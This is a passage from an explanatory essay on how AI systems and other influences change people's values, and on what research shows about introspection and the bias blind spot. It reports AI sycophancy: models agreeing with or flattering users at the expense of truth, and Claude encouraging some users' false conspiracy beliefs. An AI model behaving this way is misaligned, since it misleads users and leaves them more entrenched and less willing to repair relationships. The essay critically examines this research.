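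Sharma and colleagues counted a value judgment as actually distorted only if the user adopted a moral view because of the AI and then regretted or disowned it for that reason. If the user had thought about the AI's view and come to regard it as truly their own, the change counted as "genuine moral learning", however large it was. By this test, they found no distorted value judgments in the 1.5 million conversations. They did find some signs of such distortion in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, and users tended to rate the conversations with those signs poorly.

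The test separates changes that people accept from changes they come to resent, but a change that people accept can still be bad. Suppose an AI convinces Marta that hiring her nephew would be unfair. She hires a stranger instead, her sister stops speaking to her, and she complains that the AI talked her into something she never believed. The study would count that as distortion. But if an AI convinced her that strangers deserve no consideration at all, and she was happy with her new outlook, it would not. The more completely an AI had changed someone's values, the less likely that person would be to disown the result. This problem appears in the study's evidence on factual beliefs. Most users who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, kept believing them and expressed no regret.

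Transcripts also can't show whether a change lasted. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a user who accepted Claude's verdict still agreed with it days later. People who regret taking advice may never tell the chatbot. The study also had no comparison group. A user who left her husband after Claude called him abusive might have left anyway, and might have been right to. To find out whether AI advice causes lasting change, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different kinds of advice and interview them about their values before and long after.

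The study also leaves out much of the flattery, because under its rules an AI that only endorses a value judgment the user already holds has not distorted that judgment. If Marta says that family comes first and Claude tells her she is right, the study would not count this as distortion, even though she may become more sure of her view and less willing to listen to the people it hurts.

Experiments suggest that AI can change people without trying to persuade them. Researchers call an AI sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of the truth. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, and in one of them participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also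 rated the replies as better and trusted the AI more. But the experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, so we don't know whether they later apologised or became slower to apologise in their next quarrel.

People like being told they are right, which is part of the problem. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Companies use people's ratings to train their models, so they could reward such behaviour by accident. However, when Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model of the kind Anthropic trains on preferences, its scores did little to encourage or discourage these replies. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. People may be handing over more of their judgment, or the mix of people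 submitting ratings may have changed.

### Learning an AI's habits

People also pick up habits from whatever they watch repeatedly. Glickman and Sharot tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), using a task unrelated to morality or politics. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an AI on those answers, and it classified 65% of the sets as sad.

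The AI exaggerated the bias because the answers it was trained on were inconsistent. A system that can't match faces to answers will be right most often if it always gives the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the AI on other sets of answers. It reproduced a 3% tilt towards "sad" when the answers were otherwise correct, but answered "sad" every time when they were otherwise random.

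A new group of 50 people then did the task alongside the biased AI. For each set of faces, they gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. At the start they said "sad" about half the time, but by the last block of trials their first answers were "sad" 61% of the time. Because they gave those answers before seeing the AI's, they had learned its bias rather than simply copied its answers. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no such change.

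Some of the difference came from what people believed about their partner. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched their answer 33% of the time. People who were told that the same AI was a human switched only 17% of the time and learned less of its bias.

In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high made their estimates drift up by about 2 points, while an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The two algorithms had equal effects by the researchers' measures, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. If people generally fail to notice what they learn from a biased AI, they will have little reason to stop using it.

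In the last main experiment, which was about stereotypes, Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% showed white men. Before seeing any of the pictures, 100 participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and sexes and picked the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time. After seeing the AI's pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, they chose him 38% of the time. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

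These experiments were careful, but they tested only part of what the term "feedback loop" implies. The researchers trained an AI on people's answers and showed its answers to other people. They did not train another AI on those people's answers to see whether the bias kept growing. They also did not test how long the bias lasted, and a habit learned in an hour of looking at faces may disappear just as quickly. It is also unclear whether the stereotype experiment changed anyone's attitude to white men. The participants may have taken the pictures as evidence, though poor evidence, of what financial managers look like.

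If people can learn bias from an AI without any argument, they might learn fairness the same way. An employer who watched an accurate system assess hundreds of applicants might gradually stop overrating the ones from her home town. That would be closer to changing a disposition than anything a short conversation has achieved. But the researchers in the dots experiment could build an accurate algorithm because they knew the right answer, and nobody has a comparable answer for how much weight an employer should give to family.

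Imitation could also make people more like one another. If millions of people learn from a few similar models, they may all drift in the same direction, harmless or not. Two experiments from 2024, cited by Sharma and colleagues, found that what people produced with AI became more alike. Barrett Anderson and colleagues found that different people's ideas were more similar when they brainstormed with ChatGPT than when they used another creativity aid. In the other experiment, by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, people wrote essays with different language models, and the essays became more similar when the model had been trained on human feedback. But the similarity came mainly from the model's sentences. The parts that people wrote themselves were as varied as before, so the experiment gave no sign that the writers themselves had become more alike.

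Speech is better evidence than writing of whether AI has changed people themselves, since speakers usually have to find their own words. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed more than 700,000 hours of talks and podcasts and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. Some of the speakers may have been reading from scripts that AI had helped to write, which would produce the same pattern. But the recordings included conversational podcasts, where scripts are less likely, so at least some of the change is probably in people's own speech.

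People who come to use the same words may still think differently. In a 2026 review, Zhivar Sourati and colleagues argue that language models are narrowing how people reason as well as how they write, because the models mostly use a few styles of explanation and users adopt them. This is plausible, but the direct evidence is mostly about text and ideas that people produce while using AI. A stronger test would have people who had used AI heavily for a year solve unfamiliar problems without it, and check whether their methods had become more alike than those of people who had not used it.

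### Who has children

AI could also change human nature by affecting who has children. This is conjecture, but it is the only one of these possibilities that could change the psychology humans inherit as a species. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks explored the idea in a speculative 2024 essay, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?* Algorithms already influence whom people meet on dating apps, and some people now treat a chatbot as a partner. Anthropic found severe emotional attachment to Claude in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, and some of those users called it their husband, wife or soulmate.

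If people who are content with an AI companion had fewer children, and genetic differences partly explained who is content with one, the genes that favor such contentment would become rarer. Later generations would then be less likely to be content with AI companions, provided nothing else changed.

Geneticists estimate the speed of such changes with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

R is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next, and h² is the trait's heritability, counting only the genetic effects that parents reliably pass on. S measures how strongly the trait affects reproduction. It is the gap between the average among parents, counting each parent once for every child, and the average among everyone in their generation.

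If heritability (h²) is 0.4 and parents score 0.05 standard deviations below the population average on willingness to settle for an AI companion, the average would fall by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, a fall of one standard deviation would take 50 generations, or about 1,400 years.

Measured genetic change in humans is also slow. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues reported on nearly 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with more of the genetic variants associated with long education had fewer children, so those variants became slightly rarer. A score based on them fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, and the researchers thought the full genetic tendency might be falling two or three times as fast. Even at 0.03 per decade, a change of one standard deviation would take more than 300 years. Over the same 80 years, much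 faster social changes led Icelanders to spend far longer in education.

Better matchmaking might have even less effect on the average person. If AI paired sociable people with each other and shy people with each other, their children would vary more widely in sociability. But if every couple had the same number of children, the genes for sociability would be as common as before.

Selection would also have to favour the same traits for centuries, but AI companions are unlikely to stay the same for even ten years. One version might keep people at home, and the next might help them date. Nobody has yet shown that AI companions change how many children people have, let alone that the effect depends on inherited traits.

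## How much do people know about why they think and act as they do?

Most people who used a biased writing assistant did not notice that their views had changed, and people who picked up a bias from an algorithm underestimated its influence. Since the 1970s, psychologists have documented similar failures that don't involve AI. The conclusion some of them drew, that people have hardly any insight into their own minds, is too strong, partly because "insight" covers several different things.

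Suppose Marta has just interviewed her nephew for the site manager's job. She may know what she is feeling, what she is generally like (such as whether she is a fair employer), and what caused a particular judgment (such as why her nephew struck her as the better candidate). She could be right about one of these and wrong about the rest. She might correctly report a warm feeling towards him but wrongly attribute it to his answers about scaffolding.

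### What people feel now

It seems hard to be wrong about one's current experience. Even the best-known sceptics about self-knowledge, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, accepted that people know their current sensations, and know their emotions and plans better than an observer.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who also ran the meat experiments, thinks this concedes too much. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he argues that people make gross mistakes about their current experience even when they are calm and paying attention. For example, many people believe they see a wide area clearly, with some blur at the edges, but if you stare straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, you probably won't be able to read it until it is almost in front of you. He gives a similar example about emotion. When his wife says he seems angry about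 doing the dishes, he searches his feelings and sincerely denies it, but he thinks she is usually right.

Neither example is decisive. In the playing card example, people correct a general belief about vision by attending to their experience more carefully, which is a point in favour of introspection. In the other, Schwitzgebel may be angry in the sense that he is ready to snap at someone, without feeling angry.

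Schwitzgebel's case is more persuasive where people disagree and nobody can settle the matter. Some people say that thinking has a distinctive feel, apart from any words or images, and others say that it doesn't. Their minds might differ that much, but it is at least as likely that some of them are wrong. Reports about dreams raise the same suspicion. In 1942 about 70% of a group of American students said they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. When Schwitzgebel put the question to students in 2001, fewer than 20% said so. Perhaps dreams changed, but the earlier students may have assumed that dreams were like the black-and-white films of their day. People report dreams from memory, though, so this is weaker evidence about how well they judge experiences they are having now.

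Schwitzgebel accepts that people are sometimes right about their own experiences. They are unlikely to be mistaken about being in severe pain, or about seeing red when they look straight at a red wall. Marta is much more likely to be mistaken when she says she feels no resentment towards her sister, because resentment can be faint, mixed with other feelings and unwelcome.

### What people are generally like

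Researchers can check what people say about their personalities against how they behave. In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire had 165 people rate their own traits, and had their friends and some strangers rate them too. She then measured each trait by giving the participants tests and tasks.

People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, while their friends were the best judges of their intelligence and creativity. The people themselves, their friends and strangers were about equally good at judging traits such as talkativeness.

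Vazire argues that whether people or their friends judge a trait better depends on how visible the trait is and how much people care about having it. Anxiety is largely hidden, so anxious people have more evidence of it than anyone else does. Anyone can hear how much someone talks, so the talker has no such advantage. Intelligence also shows in what people say and do, but most people badly want to be intelligent, which distorts their view of themselves more than their friends' view of them.

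By this reasoning, Marta's employees may judge her fairness better than she does, since they see how she treats people and have less reason to flatter her. But Vazire did not test fairness, and friends and employees have biases too. An earlier study by Vazire and Matthias Mehl suggests asking both the person and those who know them. They had people wear recorders for four days and found that friends and relatives predicted someone's everyday behaviour about as well as the person did, and that each often knew something the other had missed.

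### The stocking experiment

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the most influential case against self-knowledge, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people are mostly guessing when they explain what caused their judgments. They ask themselves what would plausibly lead someone to such a judgment, and mistake the answer for something they have observed in their own minds.

In their most famous experiment, Nisbett and Wilson set up what they said was a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position had made a difference, nearly everyone denied it, and many looked worried that they had misunderstood the question.

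People can also report influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a short documentary, with a power saw running in the corridor for some of them. Of those who heard the saw, 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, though it had made no detectable difference.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the guessing theory more directly. Women read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how facts like these would affect them.

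The readers' explanations of how they judged the applicant's intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the facts' real effects. The correlations were −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic they thought she would be and 0.11 for how flexible, so those explanations were almost useless. The women who only guessed gave much the same answers and were about as accurate on every question. If the readers had been observing their own minds, they should have done better than the women who guessed. The readers were probably right about intelligence only because everybody knows that good academic results suggest it.

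This comparison is better evidence than the stocking study, but it is still rough. Each correlation covers only five facts and compares averages across many people. If the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less, they might all explain its effect on them correctly, and the average would still show no effect.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses. They had deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations. They also said that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

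### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group had overlooked an influence, but not which members it had affected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, solved this problem with a card trick. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some rounds, the experimenter used a hidden card to give the participant the other face instead. The experimenter then asked the participant why they had chosen it.

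Each person saw 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped three. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to 26% at most. Even participants with unlimited time to choose between two quite different faces noticed no more than 27% at the time. Johansson and Hall's team call this choice blindness. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would spot such a swap.

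Some people defended the swapped face with a reason that could not have been behind their choice, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others still gave their original reason, mentioning something true only of the face they had really chosen, such as a smile, while looking at a solemn face. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices just as detailed, emotional and confident as those of real ones.

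Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also routinely make up explanations for their real choices. The experiment doesn't establish this, because people could give true reasons for their real choices even if invented reasons sound the same. Participants also had no reason to check the photographs, since photographs don't normally change when someone hands them over. The researchers had no doubt that most people would have noticed the swaps if told to look for them.

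The effect also occurs beyond choices between strangers' faces, which people may not care much about. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) swapped jams and teas after people had chosen between them, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people missed at least half of the swaps.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people would notice that their answers to moral questions had been reversed. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When people folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off the page, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning. Someone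 who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked people to read out some of their answers, repeated the reversed position back to them and asked them to explain it.

Researchers reversed two of each person's answers, and 69% of people missed at least one reversal. Raters who read the transcripts without knowing the original answers judged that 53% of people went on to argue unmistakably for the opposite of what they had first said. People who thought of themselves as having strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals. People with stronger views on a statement noticed more often, but even when they had chosen a 1 or a 9, they missed about a third of the reversals.

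Some participants may have skimmed past a changed word, but that doesn't explain how they could then argue for the new position. Their arguments don't show that they had no real opinion, either. A person can see good reasons on both sides of a question like surveillance, lean one way, and still give the reasons for the other side when a form in their own handwriting seems to show that they chose it. These participants were wrong about which reasons had moved them.

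### Can a false record change someone's mind?

If people work out what they think partly from what they seem to have said, a false record could change their opinions. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 140 people at Lund University in Sweden. Participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political proposals from 0 to 100. The tablet then moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm what the tablet showed, and the other half also had to explain it. Everyone could correct an answer by pressing a button, and they corrected 48% of the altered ones.

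A few minutes later, people rated the same proposals on paper. Their views had moved about 13 points further towards the false answer on the proposals with altered answers than on the others. That is about as far as people moved after discussing a policy with a persuasive AI, though nobody had given these people any argument. After a week, about 5 points of the difference remained.

Nearly all the movement came from answers that people had failed to correct. A week later, people were on the opposite side from their original view in 41% of those cases, compared with 12% for answers the tablet had not altered. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of accepting a false answer, because people were more likely to correct the answers they were sure of. The 5-point figure is more reliable because it includes every altered answer, and the tablet selected which ones to alter at random.

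Strandberg and colleagues also conclude that explaining a false answer changes people's views more than just confirming it. Among the uncorrected answers, those that people had explained moved about 10 points further. But across all the altered answers, the difference was only about 3 points and could easily have been chance. People who had to explain themselves corrected slightly more of the altered answers, so the ones they left uncorrected may have been the ones they cared about least. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern, which makes a fluke less likely but does not remove this problem with the comparison.

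The effect of false feedback on people's preferences does not always last. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found that people liked a face more right after it was swapped in for the one they had chosen. Strandberg and colleagues report that the effect in this study was gone a week later.

An AI system that keeps a record of past conversations could produce the same effect by accident. If it wrongly told Marta that she had once called family loyalty the most important thing in business, she might accept that she had said so, defend the view and come to believe it. None of the experiments described here tested this, and she would presumably trust a chatbot's summary less than her own mark on a scale.

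### The case for introspection

Psychologists may have underestimated people's self-knowledge by testing it badly. In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that a fair test must cover the information that guided the decision, come soon enough that people have not forgotten it, and use questions sensitive enough to pick up what they know. They found that many famous demonstrations of unconscious influence did not meet these criteria.

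One example is a gambling game in which people draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. In 1997 Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported that players began to avoid the bad decks before they could say which ones were bad. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more specific questions and found that those who were choosing well could usually say which decks were better. The players in the earlier study may have known this too, but were not asked questions specific enough to show it.

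Newell and Shanks also have a reply to the stocking experiment. Suppose a shopper works from left to right and prefers each new pair unless it seems worse than the one before. Since the pairs are identical, she ends up with the one on the far right. She was comparing quality, so she is right to say that quality guided her and that she never considered position. Nisbett and Wilson had similarly suggested that people were following a shopper's habit of looking around before choosing.

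*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that the experiment tested whether people knew what caused their decision, whereas introspection is supposed to reveal the decision process itself. A shopper might accurately remember comparing the pairs and hesitating over the third, but not know why they chose the fourth.

These replies support the shopper's account of how she chose, but her claim that the last pair was sheerer was still false. She also missed the cause that matters in practice, the order in which she saw the pairs. If Marta interviews her nephew last and prefers whoever she has seen most recently, the stranger is at a disadvantage even if Marta accurately remembers comparing the candidates.

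The best positive evidence for introspection comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave people 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then asked how much weight they had given each feature. They worked out the real weights from the choices. For example, if someone kept taking the bigger home despite a worse kitchen, size must have counted for more than kitchen quality.

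In two versions of this experiment, people chose between homes. The weights they said they gave each feature correlated with the weights they actually gave at 0.80 and 0.86 for the average person. A group of 147 decision researchers had predicted 0.44. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. When people chose between films instead, the average correlation was 0.57.

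People were worse at describing how they had combined the features, such as whether they had weighed everything or used a shortcut. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison with observers that Nisbett and Wilson had recommended. They showed each observer all of one person's choices and paid for accurate guesses about that person's weights. The observers' guesses correlated with the real weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the correlations for the people who made the choices. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson, who expected people to do no better than observers.

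The result does not prove that people looked directly into their minds. Someone who knows she has always hated small rooms may infer that size mattered, while an observer would not know this about her. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. But the researchers also made introspection easy by setting out every feature in a table and telling people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others.

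### When are people's explanations reliable?

The two sides disagree more about how people get their reasons right than about when they do. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would explain themselves accurately whenever the real influence is easy to notice and seems a likely cause. The size of a home meets both conditions, but the position of a pair of stockings, though easy to notice, seems an absurd reason for preferring them. How firmly people held the view in the first place also matters. *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) links invented explanations to weakly supported decisions. This fits the finding that people corrected false answers more often when they had been sure of their original answer.

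Marta might therefore know quite well that she puts reliability ahead of experience when she hires. If she made 100 choices between invented applicants, the priorities she described would probably match her choices fairly closely. She could still be badly wrong about why her nephew got the job, because favouritism may make him seem more reliable to her without changing how much weight she gives to reliability.

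Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments shows how this can happen. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. In one version he was warm, and in the other he was cold and intolerant. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. Those students said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made them find these things irritating.

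Marta could make the same mistake in reverse, and think that she favours her nephew because he is dependable, when he only seems so to her because she loves him. If she examined her own reasons, she would conclude that she had chosen the more dependable man. She would be more likely to discover the error by asking a colleague to score the candidates' written answers with the names removed.

Whether she could easily detect an AI's influence would depend on whether it changed her priorities or her impression of the applicants. If the AI persuaded her to care more about experience and less about reliability, she would have a fair chance of noticing the change. If it summarised the applications in a way that made the stranger sound unreliable, her priorities would stay the same, and she could describe them accurately but still hire the wrong person.

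## Why do people see bias in others and miss it in themselves?

Marta could examine her reasons for hiring her nephew and honestly conclude that she chose him because he seemed dependable. If a rival builder hired his nephew and gave the same reason, she would probably suspect favouritism. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in other people's judgments than in one's own. It would make it harder for any AI to argue people out of their biases, because people who think they are unbiased have little reason to listen.

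### Students, classmates and air travellers

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight biases to 24 Stanford students and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how strongly they and the average American showed each one. One was the self-serving bias, which is taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. The students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

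Stanford students might be less biased than most Americans, so the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. These students still rated themselves as less biased, but the gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80 and was detectable for only four of the eight biases. Travellers waiting for flights at San Francisco airport also claimed to be less biased than the other travellers there.

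People did not claim to be better in every way. The second group of students rated themselves slightly more prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a job will take), though the difference could have been due to chance. People generally notice these failings in themselves, even if only afterwards.

In another of the studies, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on good qualities, such as dependability, and bad ones, such as selfishness. Of these, 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The researchers then told them that 70–80% of people do this and asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 thought it would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves, while 63% thought it would match their ratings and 13% thought they had been too modest.

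To create a bias, researchers in the last study gave 20 pairs of students a fake test of "social intelligence" and told one member of each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the students showed the expected bias, and the one told they had done well had a higher opinion of the test. Students in these pairs thought their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion of the test (4.30 on a scale from 1 to 7) more than their own score had influenced their own opinion (3.57).

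Nearly all of that difference came from the students who had supposedly done well, since those who had supposedly failed saw about as much bias in themselves as in their partners. Fifteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern would be familiar to anyone who has complained about an exam or a promotion and been told they were just bitter about the result.

### Can 85% of people be less biased than average?

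In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues gave 661 Americans a questionnaire about 14 biases, including a tendency to be less generous to people of other races. Each person rated themselves and the average American from 1 to 7 on every bias. The researchers subtracted each self-rating from the rating for the average American, then averaged the differences to get a blind spot score. The mean score was 1.48. About 85% of people scored above zero by a fairly lenient statistical test, and only one person scored clearly below zero. Summaries often say that 85% of people called themselves less biased than average, but the researchers never asked this directly.

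The 85% figure proves little by itself, because most people can be below an average. If nine people each make two biased judgments a week and a tenth person makes 22, the average is four, and nine of the ten are right to say they are below it. Pronin and colleagues overlooked this when they calculated that at most 46 of their 91 students could have been better than average. That is true only if "average" means the person in the middle.

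A few very biased people can put everyone else below the average, but they don't explain the mean gap of 1.48 points as easily. If all ten people in the example rated themselves accurately, their self-ratings would average four, the same as the group's true average. So the gap suggests that people underrated their own bias, overrated other people's, or both, unless the people who took the survey were much less biased than other Americans. It doesn't show which individuals were wrong.

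To find out whether people who claim to be less biased really are, researchers have to measure their biases. Scopelliti and colleagues gave 100 people six tests of decision-making, including one of whether they would stick with a bad plan because of what they had already spent on it. Blind spot scores had no detectable correlation with results on any of the six. But the tests mostly covered different errors from the 14 biases in the questionnaire, so someone could have been right about how prone they were to those biases and still have done badly on the tests.

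In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022), Mandel, Collins and colleagues tested 404 Americans and Canadians for six biases and later asked them how prone they and other people were to the same six. People who said they were less prone than others to the halo effect, which is letting one good quality influence one's judgment of the others, did show less of it. For the other five biases, the researchers detected no connection between people's claims and their test results. However, each person saw only one version of each test, which is a rough way to measure an individual's bias and could hide a modest connection.

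### A doctor accepts a free trip

Suppose a drug company flies a doctor to a conference at a beach resort, and she then prescribes its blood pressure drug more often. If someone asks whether the trip influenced her, she thinks back over her recent prescriptions and remembers considering the side effects and what else each patient was taking. She does not remember thinking about the trip, so she concludes that it made no difference.

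The doctor's memory may be accurate. The trip could still have made her like the company, so that its trial results seemed a little more convincing and the side effects a little less worrying, much as Marta's love for her nephew makes him seem dependable. She would notice only that the drug seemed good. She would find no trace of bias in her mind whether or not the trip had influenced her, so finding none is almost no evidence that it didn't.

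She then hears that a colleague went on the same trip and prescribes the same drug. She can't search his mind, so she judges him by his conduct, which looks bad. He judges her the same way and reaches the same conclusion. Pronin calls this the introspection illusion. People treat their own introspection as a reliable guide to the causes of their judgments, but distrust other people's.

Real doctors give similar answers. In a survey reported in 2001 by Michael Steinman and colleagues, 61% of trainee doctors said drug company promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed other doctors were equally unaffected. In 1992 James Orlowski and Leon Wateska reported on a hospital whose doctors had gone on trips to resorts paid for by the makers of two drugs. Most of the doctors had expected the trips to make no difference, but the hospital's use of both drugs more than doubled.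 The doctors may have learned something useful on the trips, but that information would have come from the companies selling the drugs.

### Is introspection to blame?

In 2007 Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested this explanation. People said they relied more on looking into their own minds when judging their own bias, and more on how people generally behave when judging someone else's. This difference might exist only because nobody can look into another person's mind. So the researchers recorded people saying whatever came into their heads as they considered whether they had been biased, and played the recordings to observers. The speakers concluded that they were probably unbiased, but the recordings did not convince the observers.

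Pronin and Kugler also taught some people how much unconscious processes affect judgment, and therefore how little introspection can reveal. Those people stopped claiming to be less biased than their peers. This supports the explanation well, because changing what people believed about introspection removed the blind spot. But the lesson may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The experiment also measured only what people said about themselves. The doctor could read the same material, admit that she is as easily influenced as her colleagues, and still prescribe the drug.

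Mandel and colleagues got a weaker result when they asked people how they had judged themselves and others. In both cases, people said they relied more on how people generally behave than on introspection, although the difference was smaller when they judged themselves. The extent to which they favoured introspection for themselves accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their blind spots.

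However, both teams asked people how they had reached a judgment, and people are often wrong about that, as Morris and colleagues found in a study of people choosing homes. A doctor could judge herself unbiased by looking inward, then sincerely report that she had thought about how doctors in general behave.

The results for students' parents are harder to reconcile with the introspection illusion. Pronin and colleagues also had their first group rate one of their parents. The students thought the parent was about as biased as they were and less biased than the average American, even though they could not look into a parent's mind any more than a stranger's. The researchers suspected that people were reluctant to claim superiority over their own family. They also mentioned early survey results from Northern Ireland, where nationalists and unionists each saw the other side as more prone to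 bias than their own. Perhaps people give the benefit of the doubt to anyone they feel close to, in which case the blind spot is partly another form of favouring one's own group.

### Motive, naive realism and the wording of surveys

Pronin (2007) also attributes the blind spot to people's wish to think well of themselves and to naive realism, the belief that one sees things as they are.

People probably miss their own biases partly because they want to think well of themselves. For the airport survey, Pronin and colleagues had six psychology students rate how badly each bias reflects on a person and how aware people eventually become of having shown it. The worse the students rated a bias, the more the travellers claimed to be free of it, with a correlation of 0.70. The travellers also tended to claim more freedom from biases that the students thought people rarely notice in themselves,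 but that correlation was weaker and could have been due to chance. The biases rated most unflattering were mostly the ones rated hardest to notice, so the survey could not separate the two explanations.

Vanity doesn't fully explain why people miss their own biases. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 156 people how they compared with others at two easy tasks, including using a computer mouse, and two hard ones, including juggling. People with high blind spot scores rated themselves higher at the easy tasks than people with low scores did, but lower at the hard ones. Someone who mainly wanted to feel superior would have no reason to rate themselves lower at juggling. These people seem to have thought about their own ability and forgotten that nearly everyone can use a mouse and hardly anyone can juggle. Blind spot scores also had no detectable correlation with narcissism.

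Naive realism leads people to suspect bias when others disagree with them. If Marta thinks she sees the candidates as they are, she will expect any reasonable person to agree with her. When her foreman prefers the stranger, she will wonder what is distorting his judgment. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that the blind spot comes partly from how often people find that others' opinions differ from their own.

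If they are right, people with large blind spots should take less notice of what others think. Scopelliti and colleagues tested this by having 178 people guess the weights of 30 household objects. After each guess, people saw someone else's and could change their own. The researchers then calculated how much weight they had given to the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

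Someone who first guesses 10 kilograms, sees another person's guess of 20 and settles on 12 has moved a fifth of the way toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.2. People with low blind spot scores gave advice an average weight of about 0.22, and people with high scores about 0.16. The difference is small, but hardly anyone cares how much a dustbin weighs, and people might well be more stubborn about politics or their families.

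Mandel and colleagues have a more mundane explanation. In a typical survey, people are told that psychologists have found a certain bias in people generally, and then rate how much the average person shows it. The sensible answer is "quite a lot", because they have just been told so. They have been told nothing about themselves in particular, so they are freer to give themselves a low rating. As this explanation predicts, ratings of others varied less than self-ratings. In the first of their two experiments, 74% of people rated others above the middle of the scale, but only 50% rated themselves there.

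A real blind spot would also lead people to rate others as more biased than themselves, so the second of these results fits both explanations. The wording also doesn't easily explain why the Stanford students claimed no advantage over their classmates on procrastination or the planning fallacy, which were on the same questionnaire. The wording may exaggerate the blind spot, but it is unlikely to have created all of it. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions without first telling people how common each bias is.

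### Does intelligence help?

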